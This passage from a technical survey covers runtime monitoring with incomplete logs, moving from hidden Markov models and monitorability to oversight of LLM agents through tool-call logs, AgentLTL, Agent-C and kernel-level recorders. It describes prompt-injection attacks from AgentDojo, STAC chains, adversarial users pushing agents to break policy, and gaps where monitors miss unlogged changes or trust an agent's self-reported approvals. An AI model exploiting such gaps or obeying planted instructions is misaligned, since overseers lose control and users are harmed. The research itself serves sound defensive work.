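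They describe the system with a hidden Markov model. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states, which nobody observes directly. The model gives the probability of starting in each state, the probability A(i, j) of moving from state i to state j, and the probability B(j, e) that state j produces event e. In the deployment example, the hidden states could be "colleague away" and "colleague working", with unlogged changes only while the colleague is working. Changes would then come in bursts, which a constant 1% rate can't represent.

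The forward algorithm, a standard method for these models, computes the probability that the model produces the log so far and ends in a given state. Stoller and colleagues track the state of the monitor as well. Write α(i, m) for the probability that the model produces the log so far, ends in state i, and leaves the monitor in state m. When the log records an event e, the new value is

α′(j, n) = B(j, e) · Σ α(i, m) · A(i, j)

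where the sum covers every state i and every monitor state m from which e leads to n.

Where the log has a gap, the algorithm considers every event that could have occurred, weights each one by its probability in the model, and updates the monitor accordingly. It repeats this for each missing event. If the number of missing events is unknown, it averages over a probability distribution of gap lengths. If the log doesn't mark gaps, the user can insert a possible gap at the beginning and after every entry. At the end, the probability that the property holds is the share of the total probability in accepting monitor states.

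With a single hidden state and a constant 1% rate, this reproduces the calculation above. After the test, the monitor is in "tested" with probability 1. Each missing step moves 1% of the remaining probability from "tested" to "untested", which leaves 82% in "tested" after 20 steps. The deployment then moves the other 18% from "untested" to "violated". The earlier monitor for erased events listed the same three situations without probabilities.

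### Accuracy and computing time

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover. The rule required every instrument command to be followed by a report of success, with no report of failure in between. They generated 200 logs with an average of 587 events each, and about half of the logs broke the rule. They learned the model's probabilities from one half of the logs, recorded in full, and hid 47% of the events in the other half.

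To measure accuracy, they grouped cases with similar estimates and compared the average estimate in each group with the fraction that actually satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.0205. When they checked the remaining events as if the log were complete, the average difference was 0.3135, about 15 times as large.

The algorithm received the position and length of every gap, and the researchers used the original logs to assign each missing event to the right command. An ordinary log wouldn't provide this information. The accuracy measure only compares the estimates with observed frequencies. A monitor that gave every case the same probability, equal to the overall share of compliant cases, would get a perfect score of 0 but wouldn't help find the failed commands.

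Stoller and colleagues give no figure for the time the estimation itself takes. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, report that it often added more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events. That is a serious drawback, because the gaps arose from switching the monitor off to save time. They describe two cheaper versions:

- One calculates the possible updates in advance and stores them in a table, treating nearly equal probability distributions as the same. It is fast during the run, but greater accuracy needs a larger table, and someone must know in advance what kinds of gap can occur.
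- The other, called particle filtering, simulates many copies of the system. It moves each copy forward at random, gives more weight to copies that fit the next log entry, and resamples according to those weights. More copies yield better estimates but take more time and memory.

The second version can also use "peek events", which are low-overhead observations of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. In *Adaptive Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2012) use the estimates to predict how likely each monitor is to encounter a violation soon. Their system then uses these predictions to control which events it observes.

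### Error as small as desired

An estimate of 18% may be the best a monitor can ever do, or later entries may push it towards 0 or 100%. In 2011, Sistla, Žefran and Feng introduced a definition of monitorability for stochastic systems that separates these cases. It uses two measures, which *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of the project, relates to false and missed alarms:

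- Acceptance accuracy is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm, given that the run satisfies the property. The remainder is the rate of false alarms.
- Rejection accuracy is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm, given that the run violates the property. The remainder is the rate of missed alarms.

A system is strongly monitorable for a property if a single monitor has both accuracies equal to 1. It is monitorable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor has both accuracies above 1 − ε. A smaller ε may need a different monitor, usually one that waits longer.

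Some questions that no log can settle with certainty are monitorable in this sense. Suppose the team keeps a copy of the deployed file and repeatedly compares it with the tested version, using a check that is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the file has changed. Any series of results could come from a changed or an unchanged file, so the three-valued verdict on the deployment stays "?" forever. But if the errors are independent, a majority vote soon becomes reliable. It is wrong 10% of the time after one check, 2.8% after three, 0.9% after five and 0.09% after nine. The system is not strongly monitorable, because any finite series of results that triggers an alarm has some chance of coming from an unchanged file.

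This depends on each check adding new evidence. If the check errs because it ignores one kind of change, repeating it produces the same error. If x leaves no trace, the rest of the log looks the same whether or not the file changed during the 20 steps. Any monitor then raises alarms equally often in both cases, so its two accuracies add up to 1 and improving one worsens the other. The 18% estimate is still correct under the model, but no later entry will change it.

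*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) gives an exact criterion for monitorability in finite-state models. It derives two models from the original, one describing the system's behaviour on violating runs and the other on satisfying runs. The property is monitorable exactly if some set of infinite logs has probability 1 under the first model and 0 under the second. This set might be the logs in which a particular event occurs with a certain long-run frequency. No finite log determines that frequency, but longer logs give increasingly good estimates of it.

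An algorithm can test this criterion in polynomial time. The 2011 paper had claimed that the problem was undecidable for finite-state systems, but Kiefer and Sistla corrected this error. Deciding strong monitorability is PSPACE-complete, so the weaker condition is easier to check, as far as anyone knows.

They also give an example of how long a monitor may have to wait. One system produces the event a with probability 1/2 + δ at each step, and the other with probability 1/2 − δ. The number of observations a monitor needs to reduce the error to ε is proportional to log(1/ε)/δ². Making the error ten times smaller adds a fixed number of observations, but halving δ quadruples the number needed.

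One of Kiefer and Sistla's monitors raises an alarm on violating runs with probability 1 and limits the chance of ever raising one on a satisfying run. It compares how likely the log is under each model and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. With the 10% check, each "changed" result multiplies the ratio by nine, and each "unchanged" result divides it by nine. If the alarm requires four more "changed" results than "unchanged" ones, a changed file triggers it after five checks on average. An unchanged file has only a 1 in 6,561 chance of ever triggering it, but the monitor never confirms that the file is unchanged.

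### Estimating the rate

The team still needs to estimate the rate of hidden changes. If x leaves no trace, the log has the same probability at every rate, so the rate can't be estimated from any number of these logs. Stoller and colleagues learned their model from logs recorded without gaps. In the deployment example, the team would need a similarly complete record, such as the file store's history or data from a trial period with a file watcher.

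Even with good records, the estimate is quite uncertain. If the team observes 10 changes in 1,000 fully recorded steps, the best estimate of the rate is 1% per step, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The chance of a violation after 20 steps could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Recording no changes in 300 steps doesn't rule out a 1% rate either, since at that rate about one in 20 such records would show no changes. These figures assume that the environment behaves as it did during the trial. A new colleague or scheduled job can make them out of date without affecting the log.

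Logged checks give some information about the rate. If they flag 90% of changed files, they should report a mismatch for about 16% of deployments at a 1% rate and 58% at a 5% rate. But the team can estimate the rate this way only if it knows how reliable the check is. Mismatches in 16% of deployments could also mean that 36% of the files had changed and the check caught only 45% of them. The chance that a file had changed despite a clean check would then be 24% instead of 2.2%.

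Such errors can change the right decision. The Sistla project's summary describes raising an alarm either when the estimate crosses a fixed threshold or when the expected loss from raising the alarm is lower than that from continuing. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for running a new test and 20 for deploying a changed file. If there is an 18% chance that the file has changed, the expected loss from deploying is 3.6 units, so the agent should test again. After a clean check, the expected loss falls to 0.4, so the agent should deploy. But if the true rate is 5%, the expected loss after the clean check is 3.0, and the agent should have tested again.

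### Environments without a fixed rate

An intruder doesn't change files at a fixed rate. She may wait for the interval between test and deployment, and if she knows what the check misses, she can make only changes of that kind. A clean result is then no evidence that she left the files alone, even if the check catches 90% of ordinary changes.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) models such choices with a Markov decision process, which has random transitions like those of a hidden Markov model, but also choices to which it assigns no probability. The paper's example is an aircraft approaching a runway that a ground vehicle may cross. The designers can estimate how often the aircraft's sensors misjudge the vehicle's position, but may have no basis for giving the driver's decisions a probability. The monitor calculates the risk under every possible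 strategy for making the choices, given its observations so far, and reports the highest.

A monitor that only tracks which states are possible needs one set of states, and a monitor for a hidden Markov model needs one probability distribution over states. When a model has both nondeterministic choices and probabilities, the monitor has to track many distributions, because each strategy for making the choices can lead to a different one. Junges and colleagues give models with 2n + 1 states in which 2^n distributions matter. The monitor can't safely drop states with small probabilities, because the next observation may be possible only in a state it has dropped.

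Their alternative takes polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the log. It copies the model once for each observation in the log and sends every run that doesn't match an observation back to the start. It then calculates the highest probability of a bad outcome under any strategy.

In the deployment example, if the intruder can change the file at will, the highest risk is 100%. A clean check doesn't lower it, because if the intruder always changes the file, every clean result is a miss. The lowest risk is 0, so the team learns no more from the worst-case calculation than it did from ?.

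The result is more useful if the chance of a change in the environment has an upper limit. If that chance can vary from step to step but never exceeds 5%, the risk is at most 64% without a check and 15% after a clean one. The team then doesn't need the exact rate, but it does need a reason to believe the limit. The known schedule of an automated job might provide one, but an intruder's past inactivity would not.

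## What the tool-call logs of language-model agents allow

The log in the deployment example has only a few kinds of entry, but a real tool-call log contains the name and arguments of each call, the tool's reply, and often the messages between the user and the agent. How much a monitor can decide from such a log depends on what the policy is about.

### Four kinds of policy

The table gives one policy for each kind of fact a monitor may need. It assumes that the log contains every call and every reply, and nothing else.

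| What the policy is about | Example | Can the log show that an action complied? | Can it show that an action broke the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the calls | The agent never requests two refunds for the same order. | yes | yes |
| the results that tools report | The agent pays only payees that an earlier account lookup returned. | yes | yes |
| the state of the world | The agent deploys exactly the version that last passed its tests. | no | only if no test has passed at all |
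| the acts of others | Nobody changes the file between the test and the deployment (property D). | no | yes, if no test has passed or the agent itself edited the file after the latest one |

All four are safety properties that the agent could still break later, so the only final verdict the monitor can reach on a whole run is "false". It reports every violation of the rules about calls and results but misses some violations of the other two.

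The state rule is the hardest to decide from the log. If the log shows a test, then an edit, then a deployment, an unlogged change may have restored the tested version before the deployment, so the log can't even prove a violation. The same log can prove a violation of D, because the file was still changed even if it was later restored. If the deployment tool compares the contents itself and reports the result, the state rule becomes a rule about results.

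The first row requires a fairly detailed log. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs that record individual calls from those that record only events of a whole run or messages between agents. Logs of the latter two kinds can't support a rule about refunds. The payee rule also needs the log to link two calls. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), recommends recording which tool the agent chose, its arguments and output, and where the output was used later.

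Even a complete tool-call log records only what the agent requested, which may differ from what was executed. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines how a command can change between the model and the program that runs it. In PowerShell, for example, an argument containing a double quote or a backslash may arrive in a different form. In 199 recorded sessions, the paper counts 11,982 calls whose form exposes them to such changes, though this count doesn't show that any of them changed. The paper also notes that resuming a conversation copies its earlier calls into the new transcript. A monitor that read both transcripts as one log would count a single refund twice and wrongly report a violation of the refund rule.

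### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well temporal rules work on logs that already exist. They took runs recorded for three public benchmarks and replayed them through the MonPoly monitor without running any agent:

- AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in an email or a web page can divert an agent from its task. Most of the figures below come from its runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.
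- STAC contains chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.
- R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

Their rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval is one of five rules with the same form. The other four cover switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating a device or changing a setting.

| Recorded runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Benign runs flagged |
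|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the benchmark has none |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| AgentDojo, banking tasks only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel tasks only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Two other monitors, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness and one developed separately, confirmed MonPoly's calculations by flagging the same 347 STAC chains. The pattern also holds for models other than GPT-4o. Across the 22 undefended models in AgentDojo's records, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

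Benign runs trigger alarms because the logs contain almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues searched by tool name and found an approval in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. Without approvals, the rule "every transfer needs an earlier approval" prohibits all transfers. A list of risky keywords would have flagged the same AgentDojo runs. The banking figures are so high because the attacker's goal and the customer's request both involve moving money.

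These alarms are correct, because the benign runs did break the rule. The rule requires approval, but an AgentDojo user sends only one message, which sets the task, and has no later turn in which to approve anything. None of the benchmark's 68 tools requests approval either. The approvals are missing from the log because they never happened, not because the log failed to record them.

In STAC, a strict search of the user's messages found wording that grants permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

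The replay also depended on translating tool names into events, which Kekatos and colleagues did by keyword. Their first list of approval words included "ack", which is also in "slack", so 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this and a similar mistake with read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. With other reasonable ways of classifying the tools, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and benign alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

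An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in a further 17.7% it fired at that call. Early alarms typically came one tool call ahead. Because these are replays, they don't show what an agent would have done if stopped. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking calls automatically. In about 29% of STAC cases, such rules cannot detect the harm because it lies in the meaning of a text, such as a message the agent sends, and not in the order or arguments of the calls.

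### Known payees

A more specific rule uses information that the logs do contain. For banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval requirement with

G(transfer(p) → O known(p))

for every payee p. A payee is known if it appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in account data. A transfer to a supplier the customer has paid before is then allowed, while a transfer to an account number found only in the text of an email raises an alarm. They wrote a similar rule for emails to people outside the user's contacts.

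| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule removes almost half of the benign alarms and loses about an eighth of the detections. With only 25 benign banking runs, the 95% intervals for the benign alarm rates without and with the rule (44% and 24%) overlap. The researchers therefore pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule removed the alarm in 75 of them and added none. It could not have added any, because in this data the new rule can fire only where the old one did. The evidence for the rule is therefore the 75 removed alarms and the largely unchanged detection.

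Text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads can mislead a monitor that trusts the contents of its log.

### What a benchmark would need to record

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, to find out whether approvals are simply hard to record. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing the database.

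| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the risky call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool. Users give approval in their messages, each time replying to a message in which the agent proposed something without yet making a call, so a monitor that read only the calls would miss every approval. τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the five rules would catch when approvals are present. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's conversation format with AgentDojo's attacks.

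The three attack benchmarks also don't record clock times, structured state, or whether an action can be reversed. Rules with time limits therefore can't be tested on them, so the researchers wrote their own logs to demonstrate such rules. One such rule lets data leave the system only if consent is at most 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for the same export 48 hours after consent. This test confirms that the logic can express the rule but doesn't measure how often agents break it.

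Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry have twelve fields:

- timestamp, session_id and actor
- tool, action, object and recipient
- source and trust_domain
- approval_id
- state_before and state_after

Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. A field for user approval will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve during the conversation.

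The two state fields matter most for the deployment example. Suppose each entry contains a fingerprint of the file before and after the call. If the fingerprint after the test differs from the one before the deployment, and no edit was logged in between, something unlogged must have changed the file. The monitor can then report a violation of D that it could not detect from an ordinary call log. More generally, whenever a call records the file's state, the monitor can compare it with the state recorded after the previous call to check for unlogged changes.

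As with the earlier content checks, matching fingerprints can't confirm that D's condition was met.

The paper describes the fields as easy to record because each is available when the agent calls a tool. That is plausible for timestamps and session numbers, but for state it depends on the tool. Fingerprinting a single file is quick. For a mailbox or a customer database, someone has to decide which part counts as the state, and reading that part may require another request.

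### AgentLTL

Other researchers check calls before they run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses linear temporal logic on finite runs, extended with variables for data such as file names, so a rule can require the agent to eventually close every file it opens. Each log entry contains the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run.

Before each call, AgentLTL appends the proposed call to the log and checks the rules. It intervenes only if the log is now a bad prefix for one of them, meaning no continuation could satisfy that rule. Requirements such as "a citation eventually follows every search" have no bad prefix, so AgentLTL checks them after the run ends.

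Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix, which is a weaker condition than being a safety property. The retest policy requires a passing test after every edit and before any deployment. It is enforceable by this definition, but no check made during the run can catch an agent that edits and never tests again.

The paper doesn't prove that an agent under AgentLTL will obey its rules, and one of AgentLTL's two modes allows violations by design. In "block-and-warn" mode, AgentLTL blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. In "soft-block" mode, it ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

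Seven models each ran twelve procedures built from simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model and mode. Each run's score was the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Block-and-warn raised the average score of five models and slightly lowered that of the other two, which had already scored well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, from 0.60 to 0.87. Three models scored lower with soft-block than with no enforcement, since a model can't recover from a mistake once its run is over.

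They also used the score as a training reward for a model with 4 billion parameters. On the full benchmark, the model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The model also improved on patterns and tool names that had not appeared in training.

The paper also tests the rule that every name, path or number in the agent's answer must have appeared in some tool's output. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in public Python projects. With an ordinary prompt, the largest model was right about half the time, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that it was recalling the projects from training. A monitor can detect such answers from the log, which contains both the answer and the tool outputs. A refusal to answer also satisfies the rule, since it contains no names, paths or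 numbers to check.

Every verdict from AgentLTL concerns the recorded calls and their results. The arithmetic tools always return the same output for the same input, so no outside change could affect the main experiment. In the deployment example, if the file changed between the test and the deployment and the change was not logged, the log would still be t d, and AgentLTL would let the agent deploy the changed file. In the test on Python projects, an answer could satisfy the rule by quoting a file that someone had changed after the agent read it.

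### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that comes with a proof. Its rules use predicates such as Before and After. Under one rule, the agent may look up an order only after it has successfully identified the user, and only if the order belongs to that user. Agent-C translates the rules and the log into first-order logic and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true.

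Agent-C intervenes while the model is still producing a call:

1. It parses the call the model is proposing.
2. It reads whatever the rules need to know about the tools' current state, such as who owns an order.
3. It asks the solver whether the log with this call added can still be extended to a finished run that obeys every rule.
4. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again.

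Agent-C can step back to an earlier point in the model's output and generate again from there if the model's weights are public, but it has to prompt commercial models again from the start. If the model produces no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error in place of the call.

Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems about Agent-C. The first is that if the log so far can be extended to a run that obeys the rules, it still can be after any call that Agent-C releases. The second is that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. The second theorem doesn't cover runs that end with an error marker, which can happen when the agent tries to stop before meeting a requirement, such as closing a file it has opened.

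They tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and on 34 tasks of their own, in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. The table shows the retail results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025:

| | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks: runs that obeyed the policy | 93.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary tasks: completed within the policy | 76.5% | 80.5% |
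| Adversarial tasks: runs that obeyed the policy | 23.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial tasks: user achieved the forbidden goal | 29.4% | 0% |

All five models obeyed the policy in every run with Agent-C. The best of the three smaller open models obeyed it in 38% of runs on ordinary retail tasks without Agent-C. Agent-C also usually increased the number of tasks completed within the policy, although an earlier rule-based system did slightly better than Agent-C with one model on airline tasks. The largest open model took 44% longer on ordinary tasks with Agent-C than with no guardrail.

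The researchers measured obedience from the log of each finished run, so the theorems predict a score of 100%. That score shows that the program works as designed, but not whether the logs matched the actual environment.

Agent-C includes a tool called action_confirmed, which makes approvals visible in the log by recording that the user has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so the entry is only the agent's report. Someone has to read the user's messages to find out whether the user really agreed.

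### What an unlogged change does to the guarantee

Agent-C's theorems concern a log in which each event consists of a tool, its arguments, the state read just before the call, and the output. The paper explicitly assumes that only the agent's own calls change the tools' state. In the deployment example, this amounts to assuming that x never occurs.

Some rules still work when the assumption fails, because Agent-C reads the state anew before each call. Suppose the test tool reports a fingerprint of the version it tested. A rule can then require that, before any deployment, the agent must have run a test whose reported fingerprint equals the file's current one. Here is what each system would do with a rule of this kind, or, for AgentLTL, with the nearest rule that uses only calls and results:

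| When the unlogged change happens | AgentLTL | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| between the test and Agent-C's reading of the file | allows the deployment | blocks it |
| between that reading and the deployment | allows the deployment | allows it |

In the second case, the log contains a matching fingerprint and the theorem still holds for the log, but users receive a file that nobody tested. Comparing the fingerprints and deploying the file in one indivisible step would prevent this. If the rule only requires an earlier test and doesn't read the file's state, Agent-C allows the deployment in both cases.

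### Recording what the operating system does

The agent causes some unlogged changes. If it calls a tool that runs a script, the tool-call log has one entry for the script, whatever the script does. If the script rewrites the tested file, that change is an x relative to the log, even though the agent caused it.

The operating system's kernel handles every file access, so a recorder placed there can observe changes to files. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder built with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It records when processes start, open files and make network connections. It also captures the agent's traffic with the language model before encryption or after decryption, and links the two records by process ancestry, timing and matching text. A second language model then looks for suspicious sequences of events.

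In one trial, hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model identified the attack. Recording slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks.

AgentSight passes on only events from the agent's process and its descendants, to keep the volume manageable. A monitor for D that used this record would detect the script's change, but not a colleague's, even if she worked on the same machine. Her editor isn't a descendant of the agent's process, so the filter drops its events.

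Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, extend the record beyond the agent's descendants by passing a mark from process to process and file to file:

- A process that a marked process starts is marked.
- A file that a marked process writes to is marked.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it is marked.

If the agent writes a configuration file and a scheduled job reads it an hour later, the recorder marks the job and follows what it writes. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of this kind that was absent from the agent's own log. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. The marking is deliberately broad, so a marked process has some connection to the agent, but the agent may not have caused what the process does.

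The colleague's editor is also marked if it opens a file the agent has written. A program that replaces the file without having read anything marked is not recorded. Cui and colleagues also limit Agent-Warden to tracking when processes start and end and when ordinary files are read, written or renamed, so it does not track deletions. They assume that the kernel is trustworthy.

*Agent libOS* (2026) also cites two systems that record a whole machine, LPM and CamFlow, which track every interaction passing through the kernel. The paper's own system covers less, linking the records of model calls, tool calls, human decisions and their effects, and marking where required evidence is missing. These marks help a monitor avoid unjustified verdicts, but the system can't mark a change made outside it, because that change leaves no incomplete record.

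The table shows which of these records would contain a change to the tested file:

| Who or what changed the file | Tool-call log | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | Whole-machine recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent, through an editing tool | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a script the agent started | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a scheduled job on the same machine | no | no | if it has read a marked file | yes |
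| a colleague on the same machine | no | no | if her program has read a marked file | yes |
| a colleague on another machine | no | no | no | no |

The first row assumes that the editing tool runs on the recorded machine. Many agents work mainly on remote resources, such as shared documents, customer databases and cloud services. For these, the kernel of the agent's machine handles only network traffic, and other people's changes don't pass through it. A monitor for D would need a record from the service that stores the file, because that is the only place every change has to reach.
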